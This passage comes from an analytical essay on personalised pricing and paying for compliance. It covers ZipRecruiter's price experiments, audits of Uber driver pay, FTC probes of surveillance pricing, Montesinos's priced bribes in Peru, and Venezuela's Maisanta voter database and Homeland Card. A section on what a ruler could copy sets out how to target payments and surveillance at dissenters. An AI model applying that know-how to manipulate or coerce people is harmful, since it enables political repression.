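Personalised prices earned 84 per cent more than the old price, very close to the model's prediction. They earned only 10 per cent more than charging everyone 249 dollars, and Dubé and Misra estimated an 87 per cent probability that this advantage was real.

The model also estimates what ZipRecruiter could have earned with prices it did not try. The best single price was 327 dollars, which would earn 55 per cent more than the old one. Personalised prices without any limit would earn 19 per cent more than the best single price, or 86 per cent more than the old one. But those prices ran up to 6,292 dollars, and about a quarter of them were above 399 dollars, the highest price in the first experiment, so this estimate relies partly on guesses about how customers would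 respond to untested prices. With the 499-dollar limit, personalised prices would earn only 8 per cent more than the best single price. ZipRecruiter therefore gained most by learning that its customers as a whole would pay far more than 99 dollars, and much less by learning how they differed.

Other companies may gain even less. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that basing prices on customers' demographics could have raised Netflix's profit by only 0.8 per cent.

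### Who paid less

The effect on customers depends on the price used for comparison. Compared with the best single price of 327 dollars, unlimited personalised prices would have been lower for 63 per cent of employers. But customers' total surplus, the difference between what the service was worth to them and what they paid, would have fallen by 25 per cent, from about 95 dollars per employer to 71, because the minority who paid more would have lost more than the majority gained. With the 499-dollar limit, surplus would have fallen by only 2 per cent.

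The comparison with 327 dollars, however, makes personalised pricing look better for customers than it should, because ZipRecruiter never charged that much. Shortly after the first experiment it raised its standard price to 249 dollars. The median personalised price was 277 dollars, so most employers would have paid more under personalised pricing, and customers' total surplus would have been 11 per cent lower than at 249 dollars. No customer would have gained compared with the original price of 99 dollars, because every personalised price in the model was higher.

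Smaller employers and those who offered fewer benefits tended to get lower prices. Dubé and Misra point out that someone who cares about equality might therefore prefer personalised prices even though customers lose overall. They also checked what would happen if a law barred ZipRecruiter from using some of the answers, such as the job's location. Every version of personalised pricing left customers with less surplus than the best single price did, but using less data sometimes left them worse off than using more. Bergemann and colleagues had shown that this was possible in theory.

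Few employers had a reason to lie on the form, because they did not know that their answers affected the price, and false answers would have brought them unsuitable résumés. This avoids the problem of customers hiding what they would accept in order to get better terms later, at least until they learn how their answers are used.

### Pay that changes with every trip

A company that buys labour resembles a ruler who buys compliance, since both want to pay each person as little as that person will accept. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) argues that ride-hailing companies already do this. Dubal, a law professor who spent years among drivers as they organised, defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly amounts for similar work, with software setting the amounts from detailed data about them. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver named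 Domingo who had to complete 96 trips to get a 100-dollar bonus from Uber. In other weeks he got no such offer, though his friends did.

In a reply carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2023), Uber denied that it personalises fares to individual drivers and said that it ignores their acceptance rates, earnings and past trips.

Outsiders cannot easily check this because Uber keeps its formula secret. But British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the records a company holds on them, and Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to audit Uber's pay in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Working from the University of Oxford with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, they collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

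Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, which had risen from 20 to 25 per cent. In early 2023 it began to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the time, the place, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it does not disclose. Binns and colleagues compared the years before and after:

- **Hourly pay.** Counting time spent waiting for a job, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Uber counts only the time spent driving to and carrying passengers, and by that measure it fell from £37.01 to £35.91.
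- **Uber's share.** Its average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as Uber had said, but the median rose to 29 per cent. On some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.
- **Expensive trips.** The more the passenger paid, the larger Uber's share and the less the driver earned per minute.
- **Differences between drivers.** Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change.

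Ride-hailing companies may take a similar share in the United States. *FairFare* (2025) found that the platform's share averaged 30 per cent over 76,625 rides that 45 drivers gave there between 2017 and 2024.

The British figures come from volunteers who had sought out a workers' organisation, perhaps because they were already unhappy. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the new system's effect from other changes, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Drivers complained that thousands of newcomers were competing for the same jobs, which would lengthen waiting times under any formula.

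The figures also don't show that Uber sets each driver's pay based on what that driver would accept. Binns and colleagues trained a model on trips from 2023 to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and the time of day. The model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024. That leaves limited room for tailoring to the driver, though a few pence less on every trip would add up over a year.

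Refusals may also indicate how much pay a driver will accept. Kala (2025) reasons that drivers who turn down more trips appear to need a higher offer, so a company that tailored pay would offer them more. Binns and colleagues instead found that drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted slightly more offers. But drivers who refuse trips also spend longer waiting without pay, which lowers their hourly earnings whatever Uber offers them, so this comparison cannot show whether Uber offers them more.

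Drivers' suspicions affect their behaviour in any case. One driver told the researchers about refusing two jobs, wondering whether the system was now ignoring drivers who refuse, and feeling forced to take the next job whether it suited or not. If drivers believe they will get less work for refusing jobs, Uber gets some of the benefit of a threat without making one.

### How common the practice is

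The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls it "surveillance pricing" when companies use personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 its staff published early findings from the documents of six firms that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC 2025). The firms had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Some of their tools only set prices store by store. Others could record how far down a page a shopper scrolled, or which goods the shopper put in a basket and then abandoned. Several firms, describing their own products, claimed to raise clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent.

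In one hypothetical example from the findings, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion, because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who seem about to stop shopping there. A ruler who copied the pharmacy would pay waverers and give loyal supporters nothing. Many of the other examples are also hypothetical, and some of the firms objected that nobody used their tools to set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the agency had rushed out the summaries after receiving documents for a couple of months.

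In October 2026 the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, ordered Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart, Target and three airlines to explain how they set prices and pay (Smalley 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Ferguson said he was concerned that firms use personal data to find the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept. The agency thinks that offers to drivers may depend on how they use their phones or which offers they accepted before (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to reply, and the FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law.

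Until they answer, the best estimates come from industry observers. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, told Marketplace in *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that the practice was not yet widespread among mainstream retailers but was becoming more common because AI makes it easy to work out the prices.

New York State has required companies since November 2025 to disclose when they use an algorithm and personal data to set a customer's price. They must display the words "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing*. The state's attorney general must send a warning before seeking fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect*. The law exempts banks and insurers, as well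 as location data that ride-hailing companies use only to charge by distance and time, according to Jones Day's *New York's Novel Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025).

The notice tells customers that a company used their data, but not whether they are paying more or less than anyone else. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, a 2023 experiment, concludes that such rules should go together with teaching people how companies use their data, and that either measure alone could harm consumers.

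Other authorities want to go further. The New York City Council voted for an outright ban in November 2026 and sent it to the mayor to sign. In August, the FTC had proposed treating some undisclosed personalised prices as unfair or deceptive. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* reproduces the FTC's examples, which include a hotel that charges a guest more because their data suggest they are travelling to a funeral.

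### When customers find out

Shoppers rarely learn that others pay a different price, because they don't see each other's screens. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes how 437 volunteers revealed such differences at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, by choosing the same products from the same store at the same time in September 2025 and comparing screenshots. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price and that some shoppers saw prices up to 23 per cent higher than others did.

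According to Chain Store Age, Instacart said the tests never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. If so, the company had taken only the first step of the ZipRecruiter method, which is to show prices at random and see how people respond. Customers were angry anyway. The campaigners published their report on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, after the FTC had opened an investigation. Groundwork Collaborative reported in *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) that the company's share price had already plummeted by then.

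Fear of such a reaction costs companies money even when nobody finds out. ZipRecruiter's managers set their $499 limit mainly because they thought higher prices would create ill will, and in the model that limit removed more than half of the gain from personalising. Saunders thinks people tolerate changing prices for flights and taxis because seats and cars are scarce, but see no such reason for them in a supermarket. People may likewise resent unequal government payments less if there is a plausible reason for them, such as hardship.

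### What a ruler could copy

ZipRecruiter needed only 12 ordinary facts about each employer to set prices, and a government usually already holds far more about each citizen. A ruler could also copy ZipRecruiter's random test by offering different amounts in otherwise similar districts. He might find, as ZipRecruiter did, that his standard offer was badly wrong for nearly everyone, and that correcting it would save more than tailoring offers to individuals.

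A ruler testing payments to prevent protest would find the results harder to measure than a company testing prices. ZipRecruiter showed each price to about 790 employers, and between 85 and 280 bought at each price within minutes. If one citizen in 1,000 joins a protest in a typical year, a ruler who tested a payment on 790 people would expect fewer than one protester among them with or without the payment, and would wait a year to find out. By the usual statistical standards, he would need about 47,000 people at each level of payment to detect a payment that halved the number of protesters. Even then, he would have measured people's conduct rather than their loyalty, which they can fake if they are frightened.

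This obstacle shrinks when the ruler pays for something he can see, such as turning up to work during a strike or withdrawing a lawsuit. He then learns quickly whether each payment worked, as a company learns whether an offer led to a sale. This kind of prediction would therefore help a ruler most with people who have already made trouble in public, and least with the silent majority.

Companies also face limits that a ruler may not, since customers can reject a bad offer more easily than citizens can. Drivers are somewhere in between. One told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to the new pay system "because we do not have any other option".

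The public learned what it knows about Uber and Instacart through a legal right to personal records and from volunteers who were free to compare prices and publish them. A ruler can refuse to release such records and arrest the volunteers, but he can't stop neighbours from telling each other what they were paid. If the amounts seem unfair, the payments could cause the anger they were meant to prevent.

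## Peru, 1998–2000: bribes priced person by person

Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's security chief under President Alberto Fujimori, left unusually detailed records of the bribes he paid. Fujimori had won office in 1990 and was popular for defeating a Maoist insurgency and ending hyperinflation. Between 1998 and 2000, Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television stations and other media to get Fujimori a third term. He made people sign receipts and filmed many of the handovers. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much he paid each kind of person.

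They had transcripts of 66 meetings, which Peru's Congress had published, and some signed receipts obtained through a journalist. They also used congressional reports, insiders' testimony and their own interviews, including with the two chief prosecutors.

The record has large gaps. Nobody knows how many tapes Montesinos made. Congress holds more than 1,600 and has released only a fraction, and many Peruvians believe Fujimori took several hundred more when he fled. Some prices come from Montesinos or from subordinates who testified in return for shorter sentences, and their accounts don't always agree. Montesinos said he paid one congressman $15,000 a month, while his own bookkeeper said $30,000. The record includes very few people who refused his money.

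### The price list

| Who | Usual monthly price | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000, with one at $50,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for the largest, $500,000 for Channel 2 | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is the weakest. The receipts add up to about $100,000, and McMillan and Zoido assume they were for monthly payments. The rest of the total is their guess for 26 other judges who reportedly took bribes. Channel 5's price is also unclear. McMillan and Zoido describe it as similar to Channel 2's, but also list a $9 million contract, as large as the one for Channel 4, the most watched channel. The published article puts the largest channel's bribe at five times the opposition politicians' total, up from four times in an earlier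 draft.

Montesinos mostly sorted people into a few price bands. Of the thirteen opposition members with a monthly sum on the list, ten got exactly $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. In the earlier worked example, this kind of banding captured most of the possible saving. Montesinos tailored favours more than payments. One judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket.

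Montesinos also paid Fujimori's own ministers and members of Congress. Those on the list together drew another $148,000 a month, and five of the six members of Congress got the same $20,000. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori, who had entered politics without a party, had to buy one. Either the payments secured these allies' loyalty, or Montesinos was paying for loyalty he already had.

### What set each price

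The recipient's official income roughly set the minimum bribe. A member of Congress officially earned about $4,500 a month, plus as much again for expenses, and the higher judges' bribes were two or three times their salaries.

Bargaining then changed the price. Montesinos described offering one congressman five thousand a month, hearing that the man would spend it in a week, and settling on twenty thousand. The congresswoman who got $50,000 held out for about three weeks, with advice from her husband, the mayor of Piura. She also got help with his legal troubles.

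Montesinos could bribe politicians and judges cheaply mainly because he did not need all of them. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve members to switch sides, two more than he needed, so that no single defector could extort him by threatening to leave. He paid five more to stay in their parties as informants, and did not have to pay the other 52 opposition members. In the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. By 1997 the government had also moved 73 per cent of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them, and judges who could lose their jobs for refusing a bribe would accept a smaller one.

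Montesinos had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any channel that stayed free could broadcast what the others were hiding. Besley and Prat (2006) model this problem in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*. In their model, all outlets have the same damaging story. If the others stay silent, the one that publishes gets the whole audience, so the ruler must pay each outlet as much as it would earn by being the only one to publish.

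Suppose this audience is worth $2 million to an outlet, the ruler must spend $3 million to get $2 million to an owner discreetly, and staying in office is worth $20 million to him. If there are six outlets, he buys them all for $18 million, but if there are seven, the total would be $21 million, so he buys none and the story comes out.

### Is the most expensive check the strongest?

A television owner typically got a bribe about a hundred times as large as a politician's. McMillan and Zoido infer from the prices that television was the strongest check on the government, ahead of Congress and the courts. Economists call this revealed preference, which means judging what people value from what they choose to pay for.

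The size of a bribe is weaker evidence of what its recipient was worth to Montesinos than it looks, because a price lies somewhere between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. A bribe of $1.5 million a month shows that Channel 4 was worth at least that much to him. A bribe of $10,000 shows only that a judge was worth at least $10,000, and Montesinos might have paid fifty times more if judges had been scarce. The judges on the elections board were among the cheaper purchases, yet if they had not let Fujimori run again despite the constitutional limit on his terms, the channels would have had no third-term campaign to promote. In Besley and Prat's model, too, the price of an outlet depends on its audience and on the cost of hiding the payment, while the damage the story would do to the ruler determines only whether he buys at all.

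The owners' wealth is another possible explanation, since a few thousand dollars would hardly have interested them. The journalist Sally Bowen, who co-wrote a book about Montesinos, told American RadioWorks in *The "Vladivideos"* that the tapes shocked ordinary Peruvians because they knew these men were already very rich. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe. But a rich man can own an indebted company, so this only partly answers the point. Montesinos also persuaded a bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed, so the cash understates what their owners received.

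Montesinos's behavior is better evidence. He met the television executives every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and had staff time the coverage each side received. On one tape he dismisses the newspaper *El Comercio* for printing only 80,000 copies and says he worries about Channel 4, which reaches 2 million people.

McMillan and Zoido also give a good reason for Montesinos to fear television. Someone who reads about a scandal in a small newspaper cannot tell how many others know about it or would join a protest, whereas someone who sees it on national television knows that everyone else has seen it too. Courts and opposition politicians need that publicity to be effective. So Montesinos probably did fear television most, but the hundredfold gap in price does not measure how much stronger a check it was.

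### How he made people keep their bargains

Peruvian courts would not have enforced these deals, so Montesinos faced the commitment problem. He paid monthly, which gave people a reason to keep cooperating until the next payment. He also paid many of them more than the minimum they would have accepted. McMillan and Zoido suspect he did this so that the recipients would want to keep dealing with him. If so, the extra money served a purpose, because a congressman paid exactly his minimum would lose nothing by walking away.

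The contract with Channel 2, which McMillan and Zoido reproduce in a working paper, ran from 6 November 1999 to 9 April 2000, the day of the first round of the election. Its main terms were:

- Montesinos paid $500,000 a month in advance. If he was late he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day, rising to 5 per cent after a week.
- The channel cleared its headlines with him daily, and broadcast nothing political without his written approval. He could veto any journalist.
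- For each payment the channel signed a letter of credit, here a promise to pay the same sum to whoever held the letter. Montesinos would burn it if the channel behaved, and could otherwise demand the money back.
- There was only one copy, which he kept, and it called him "the Contractor" and left out his name.

So the owners were paid in advance, and he held security for the money. Tabloids were simpler, because he could see exactly what he was buying. *El Tío* got $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

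Members of Congress who switched sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a pledge on their honour. One pledged to take instructions directly from "the bearer of this document".

The tapes gave Montesinos a hold over everyone he had paid. Each one proved that the other person had taken the money and that Montesinos had handed it over, so he could release it only if he was already ruined. The tapes also protected him from President Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man able to destroy him.

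Montesinos claimed to avoid violence. When a subordinate suggested death threats against Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, Montesinos called the idea madness. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this was a principle, because while he paid people who could cause a scandal, he also ran death squads that killed poorer people, mostly peasants and students. In November 2026 a Peruvian court refused to release him, and he will stay in prison until 2037 for massacres by a covert army unit, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Justicia peruana rechazó excarcelar a Vladimiro Montesinos* (2026).

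Ivcher's case shows why Montesinos preferred to bribe prominent people. Ivcher says he turned down $19 million for control of his news programme. The government then stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, and because foreigners could not own television channels, a compliant judge gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Crowds protested in Lima, the country's bishops condemned the decision and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution against it. Ivcher told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that the regime paid the other owners instead of seizing their stations because it wanted to look democratic abroad. Owners could therefore demand larger bribes if punishing them would do the government more political damage.

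### The tape that got out

On 14 September 2000, three and a half months after Fujimori's re-election, opposition politicians showed reporters a tape of Montesinos handing $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, a congressman who had changed sides. Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's trusted bookkeeper, had taken the tape from his office. Luis Iberico, one of the two congressmen who obtained it, was a journalist whom Channel 9 had fired in return for $50,000 from Montesinos.

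Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, warning them that if he fell they would too. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, whose owners may have cared too much about their reputation to take a bribe, or he may have thought the channel harmless. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford cable. The bribed channels then broadcast it, perhaps because too many people already knew. Kouri said that the money was a personal loan. In November Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan. Some 1,600 people from the network later faced criminal charges, and the records that Montesinos had used to control them helped prosecutors win convictions.

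Other factors besides the tape helped bring the government down. Growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and many people thought the election had been rigged. Calderón Bentin's *The Politics of Illusion* describes massive demonstrations in Lima during the campaign. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where a bodyguard's secret recordings caught President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. Peruvians saw video of a man being handed cash, which is much harder to deny than the online transcripts Ukrainians mostly had.

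Montesinos seems to have tried again from prison. According to WOLA's *Former Peru dictator's spymaster reappears in alleged plot to swing recount* (2021), he made 17 phone calls to a retired officer in 2021, and in one he appeared to suggest bribing three of the four members of an electoral tribunal to help Fujimori's daughter Keiko in a recount. The officer revealed the recordings. Keiko lost that election but is now president.

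### What it took to run

Bribes to the politicians, judges and television channels came to about $3.5 million a month. Split among Peru's 28 million people, that would have been 13 cents each. Montesinos got far more for the money by paying a few dozen people who controlled what the rest could learn or what the law allowed.

Montesinos could set a price for each person because he knew the people he was bribing. He tapped the phones of enemies and allies, and 25 screens in his office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as Congress and the courts. He did much of the bargaining himself, and even one of his cheaper targets could take weeks. If each person had needed only an hour of his time a month, he could have managed 250 people by working 250 hours a month. Managing a million citizens would have taken 4,000 men like him, and a bookkeeper could have stolen records from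 any of them.

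## Venezuela: the list of petition signers and the Homeland Card

Montesinos could manage only the few dozen people he dealt with himself. Venezuela's government needed only conventional databases, not AI, to gather political information on millions of ordinary citizens, first from a petition and then from a benefits card. Economists later obtained the petition database and measured what happened to the people in it.

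### How a petition became a database

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998. His land reform and higher oil taxes led to mass protests, a coup that removed him for two days in April 2002, and a two-month national strike. Under his own constitution, his opponents could also force a recall vote halfway through his term if 20 per cent of registered voters signed a petition.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes the three petitions that Chávez's opponents needed to force a vote on his presidency. About 1.6 million people signed the first in November 2002, but the Supreme Court blocked it. Another 2.8 million signed the second on a single day in February 2003, and the Electoral Council ruled that this was too early in the president's term. For the third, the Council itself ran 2,700 signing stations over four days in late 2003, and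 nearly 3.5 million people came. It threw out 375,000 signatures and asked 1.2 million people to come back and confirm theirs. More than half did, which was enough to trigger a vote. Chávez won it in August 2004 with 59 per cent.

People who signed knew they were taking a risk. Chávez warned on national television that anyone signing against him would leave a name, an identity card number and a fingerprint. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, put the signers' names on his website. He said this let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

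In the spring of 2004, the names from the third petition went into a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12,394,109 registered voters. A user who typed in an identity card number saw the person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes. The program's makers must therefore have combined the electoral roll with welfare records.

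Copies of Maisanta spread through the public sector after the recall vote. An official who had never met a job applicant could now look up the applicant's politics in seconds. Maisanta did not show which signatures the Council had questioned, so someone whose signature had been forged would have looked like any other opponent.

### What signing cost

Maisanta recorded people's politics but not their wages, so Hsieh and colleagues linked it to Venezuela's national household survey, which recorded wages. They matched people by parish, birth date and sex, which they inferred from first names. The method works because few people in a parish of about 25,000 share both a birth date and a sex. It let them establish how 10 million voters had behaved, and they matched 145,937 people in the surveys from 1997 to 2006.

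Until 2004, the gaps in pay and employment between signers and non-signers hardly changed. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent compared with non-signers' earnings, and signers' employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The journal version (Hsieh and colleagues, 2011) gives the same fall in earnings and a 1.3-point fall in employment.

People who signed only the first or second petition, whose names had appeared on Tascón's website but not in Maisanta, had no measurable loss of earnings. Those who signed the third petition lost 8 or 9 per cent. The public list therefore seems to have done little harm until somebody turned it into a program that any office could search.

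Signers moved into worse jobs. Their share of public sector jobs fell by about a tenth, and more of them ended up in informal work, which usually pays less and is less secure. In a separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008, 13 per cent had changed jobs since 2002. A tenth of those, only about 17 people, said politics had played a part, though some others refused to answer.

Non-signers in the same occupations and industries did not suffer a similar fall. This is evidence against a slump in professional jobs as the cause, which could have produced the same pattern because signers were better educated than average. The figures measure only the gap between the two groups, so we can't tell from them whether the government punished signers or favoured everyone else. The two are nearly equivalent when a government has a fixed number of posts to fill.

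Hsieh and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the cost to the country. When people lose jobs that suit them, their employers lose too. If workers and employers shared the benefit of the match equally, the total loss is twice the fall in wages. Signers' wages fell by 5 per cent, and 33.7 per cent of voters in the survey had signed, so the loss is 2 × 5 per cent × 33.7 per cent, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. This estimate leaves out any gains to the people who replaced the signers, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares. Still, it suggests that such a punishment can be expensive for the economy even if the government spends almost nothing on it.

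### Who signs when signatures are public

Under the paper's simple rule, a person signs if *T* > *πP*, where *T* is how much they dislike the ruler, expressed in money, *P* is the penalty for signing, and *π* is the chance that the ruler stays in power and can impose it. In other words, people sign when their dislike outweighs the expected penalty. In earlier examples the expected penalty depended on the chance of being caught, but here everyone who signs is caught, so it depends on the chance that the ruler stays in power.

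Suppose signers face a penalty worth 500 dollars if Chávez wins the recall vote, and he has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Only people who would give up more than 300 dollars to oppose him will sign. If his chances drop to 30 per cent, that threshold falls to 150 dollars. More people therefore sign against a ruler who looks weak, much as Kuran's protesters come out when others do.

The change in income a person expects under Chávez does not affect the decision to sign, because one signature will not change the result. Apart from the penalty, that person's income would be the same either way.

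Under this rule, everyone on the list disliked Chávez by more than the threshold, while everyone else could have been anything from a devoted supporter to someone whose dislike fell just short of it. Maisanta therefore identified people who had already acted in public but revealed little about those who had kept quiet. Once people have seen signers lose their jobs, fewer will sign anything again, so the next list will be less useful. A government that wanted to keep learning about its citizens needed a source of information that people could not easily avoid.

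### The Homeland Card

Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, introduced the Homeland Card (*Carnet de la Patria*) in December 2016, during a collapse that had left much of the country short of food. The main account of its origins is a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2018). Anthony Daquin, a former security adviser at the justice ministry, told Reuters that officials got the idea on a 2008 visit to ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese telecoms company. He said intelligence agents beat him after he raised privacy concerns.

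The database began as a way to track subsidised food packages, on a platform designed by a Mexico-based company. In May 2017, activists broke into it and deleted the accounts of officials, including Maduro's. The government then signed a 70-million-dollar contract for "national security" projects and hired ZTE to build a central database and a payment app. ZTE also developed the QR code on each card, for less than 3 dollars per account. The head of its Venezuelan business said ZTE had no role in how the government collected or used the data.

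By late 2018 about 18 million people, more than half the population, had the Homeland Card. The government said people needed it to get medicine, pensions, food baskets and subsidised fuel. It also paid cardholders bonuses through Patria, the payment platform linked to the card. A Mother's Day bonus in 2017 was worth about 2 dollars, which was nearly a month's minimum wage and enough for a carton of eggs.

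DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026) describes the data Patria collects. To stay eligible for benefits, users must keep their details up to date and answer surveys about their income and what they buy. The platform records their bank transfers, the people they send money to, their relatives, the health workers who treat them and the people who borrow their cars, so it can hold data on people who never registered. The ruling party, not a government agency, holds the registration of the platform's web address.

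A ruler could use records of transfers and purchases to estimate people's acceptance prices, but there is little evidence that the government has done so. The documented bonuses went to whole categories of people, such as mothers, and the food boxes are close to a universal benefit. According to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, 81.7 per cent of households received them in 2025, including 87 per cent of those in extreme poverty and 63 per cent of those who were not poor. But the card let the government take the benefit away from individuals, the kind of threat that Oliver described.

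### The kiosks near the polling stations

The ruling party has set up kiosks called "red points" near polling stations. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) describes their use in the regional elections of October 2017. Voters could renew their cards there, and many believed that they had to vote to do so. Some said that staff kept their cards until they had voted. Late in the day, party workers could see who had not come, and they called those people.

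Before the presidential election of May 2018, Maduro promised a prize to everyone who scanned their Homeland Card at a red point. Cardholders later received a text message thanking them for their support, but they never received the prize. Like the dictator Magaloni describes, Maduro had no reason to pay once he had what he wanted.

Claims about the card range from well documented to false:

| Claim | Evidence |
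|---|---|
| The database holds people's income, medical history, party membership and whether they voted. | Documented. Employees described these records, and people who knew the system said that the hackers' screenshots looked authentic. |
| Party staff scanned cards near polling stations. | Documented. Voters, Penfold and DFRLab all describe it, and Maduro promoted it. |
| Government offices checked whether their employees had voted. | Well supported. Reuters saw a justice ministry list of employees who had not, and a manager at the state telecoms company said that offices sent it staff names to check. |
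| People without the card lost food or medicine. | Partly documented. The government made the card a requirement, and a commission headed by an opposition lawmaker reported that some people lost food boxes. The individual cases rest on testimony, such as that of a diabetic man of 76 who says a state doctor refused him insulin. |
| People who did not vote lost benefits. | Alleged. DFRLab says that this may happen, but nobody has counted the cases. |
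| The government could see how each person voted. | False. Employees of the state telecoms company said that the database showed only whether a person had voted. |

### Did benefits follow loyalty?

Government supporters were more likely to have the card. In an October 2017 telephone survey of 1,200 people by electoral experts working for the opposition, 95 per cent of Maduro's supporters said that they both held the card and had voted for the government. Francisco Rodríguez, who also worked on the Maisanta study, explains in *How Clientelism Works* (2024) why this does not show that the government rewarded loyalty. Supporters can accept a benefit in exchange for their vote without giving anything up, because they would have voted that way anyway.

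In his model, voters and parties have positions on a line, and a voter's discomfort with a government is the square of the distance between them. Suppose the government stands at 0 and the opposition at 10. A voter at 6 would have 36 units of discomfort under the government and 16 under the opposition, so they would want at least 20 units of compensation to support the government. A voter at 7 would want 40, and one at 8 would want 60. The compensation needed rises steadily with distance from the midpoint.

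Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly along the line and the government offers each of them a benefit worth 20 in return for a promised vote. All 50 government supporters accept, and so do the 10 opponents between 5 and 6. Supporters make up 83 per cent of recipients, although everyone got the same offer. If the government raises the offer to 60, it wins over 30 opponents and the supporters' share drops to 63 per cent, so recipients can look less loyal when a government tries harder to buy votes.

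Rodríguez tested this using a repeat election. In January 2022, voters in the state of Barinas unexpectedly had to choose their governor again, while those in neighbouring Apure did not. He compared how food deliveries changed in the two states. Deliveries became more likely in Barinas and increased most among moderate opposition voters and supporters of a third group of parties, as the model predicts when a government suddenly needs votes.

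The Barinas result is better evidence than the telephone survey because it follows a change that recipients did not cause, though something else particular to Barinas could still have contributed. The result could also have occurred without the government knowing anyone's politics. In the model, a single larger offer to everyone produces the same pattern because moderate opponents start accepting it. The opposition candidate won despite the food distribution.

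The evidence that the card changed votes nationally is weaker. In 2017 the government won 18 of 23 states with 54 per cent of the vote, although polls had favoured the opposition in the big urban states. Penfold adjusted for turnout and compared the results with the 2015 legislative election, held before the card existed. He calculated that the opposition lost more than 2 million votes and the government gained 656,000, which he thinks came from people who switched. He suspects the card and the food boxes were largely responsible, but he also considers other explanations, such as anger at the opposition's street protests and people voting under other people's identities. The card arrived everywhere at about the same time, so there was no comparison case like Apure.

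### Paying for votes or paying for turnout

A party that trades food for votes has a commitment problem, because the ballot is secret and people can take the food and vote as they like. The political scientist Susan Stokes, writing about Argentina in 2005, argued that party workers who live among voters can partly solve this. They know their neighbours well enough to guess who voted against the party, and can cut those people off from future handouts.

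Stokes called this perverse accountability, because voters answer to the party for their votes, when in a democracy parties should answer to voters for what they do in office. In her account, the party spends its money on mild opponents, because firm supporters need no payment and firm opponents would cost too much.

In 2008, Simeon Nichter argued instead that a party can get around the secret ballot by paying its own supporters to turn out. It then needs to know only who went to the polls, which is much easier to see than how they voted. Nichter called this turnout buying and found that it fit Stokes's Argentine survey data better than vote buying did.

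The red points seem designed for turnout buying, since they record only attendance. But turnout buying makes sense only if the people brought to the polls support the party, and in Venezuela the food boxes went to nearly everyone. Penfold reports surveys in which 63 per cent of people registered for the boxes said they had voted in 2017, hardly more than the official turnout of 61 per cent. Of those who voted, 60 per cent chose the government. If the same was true of the people party workers phoned to bring to the polls, about four in ten of them would have voted for the opposition.

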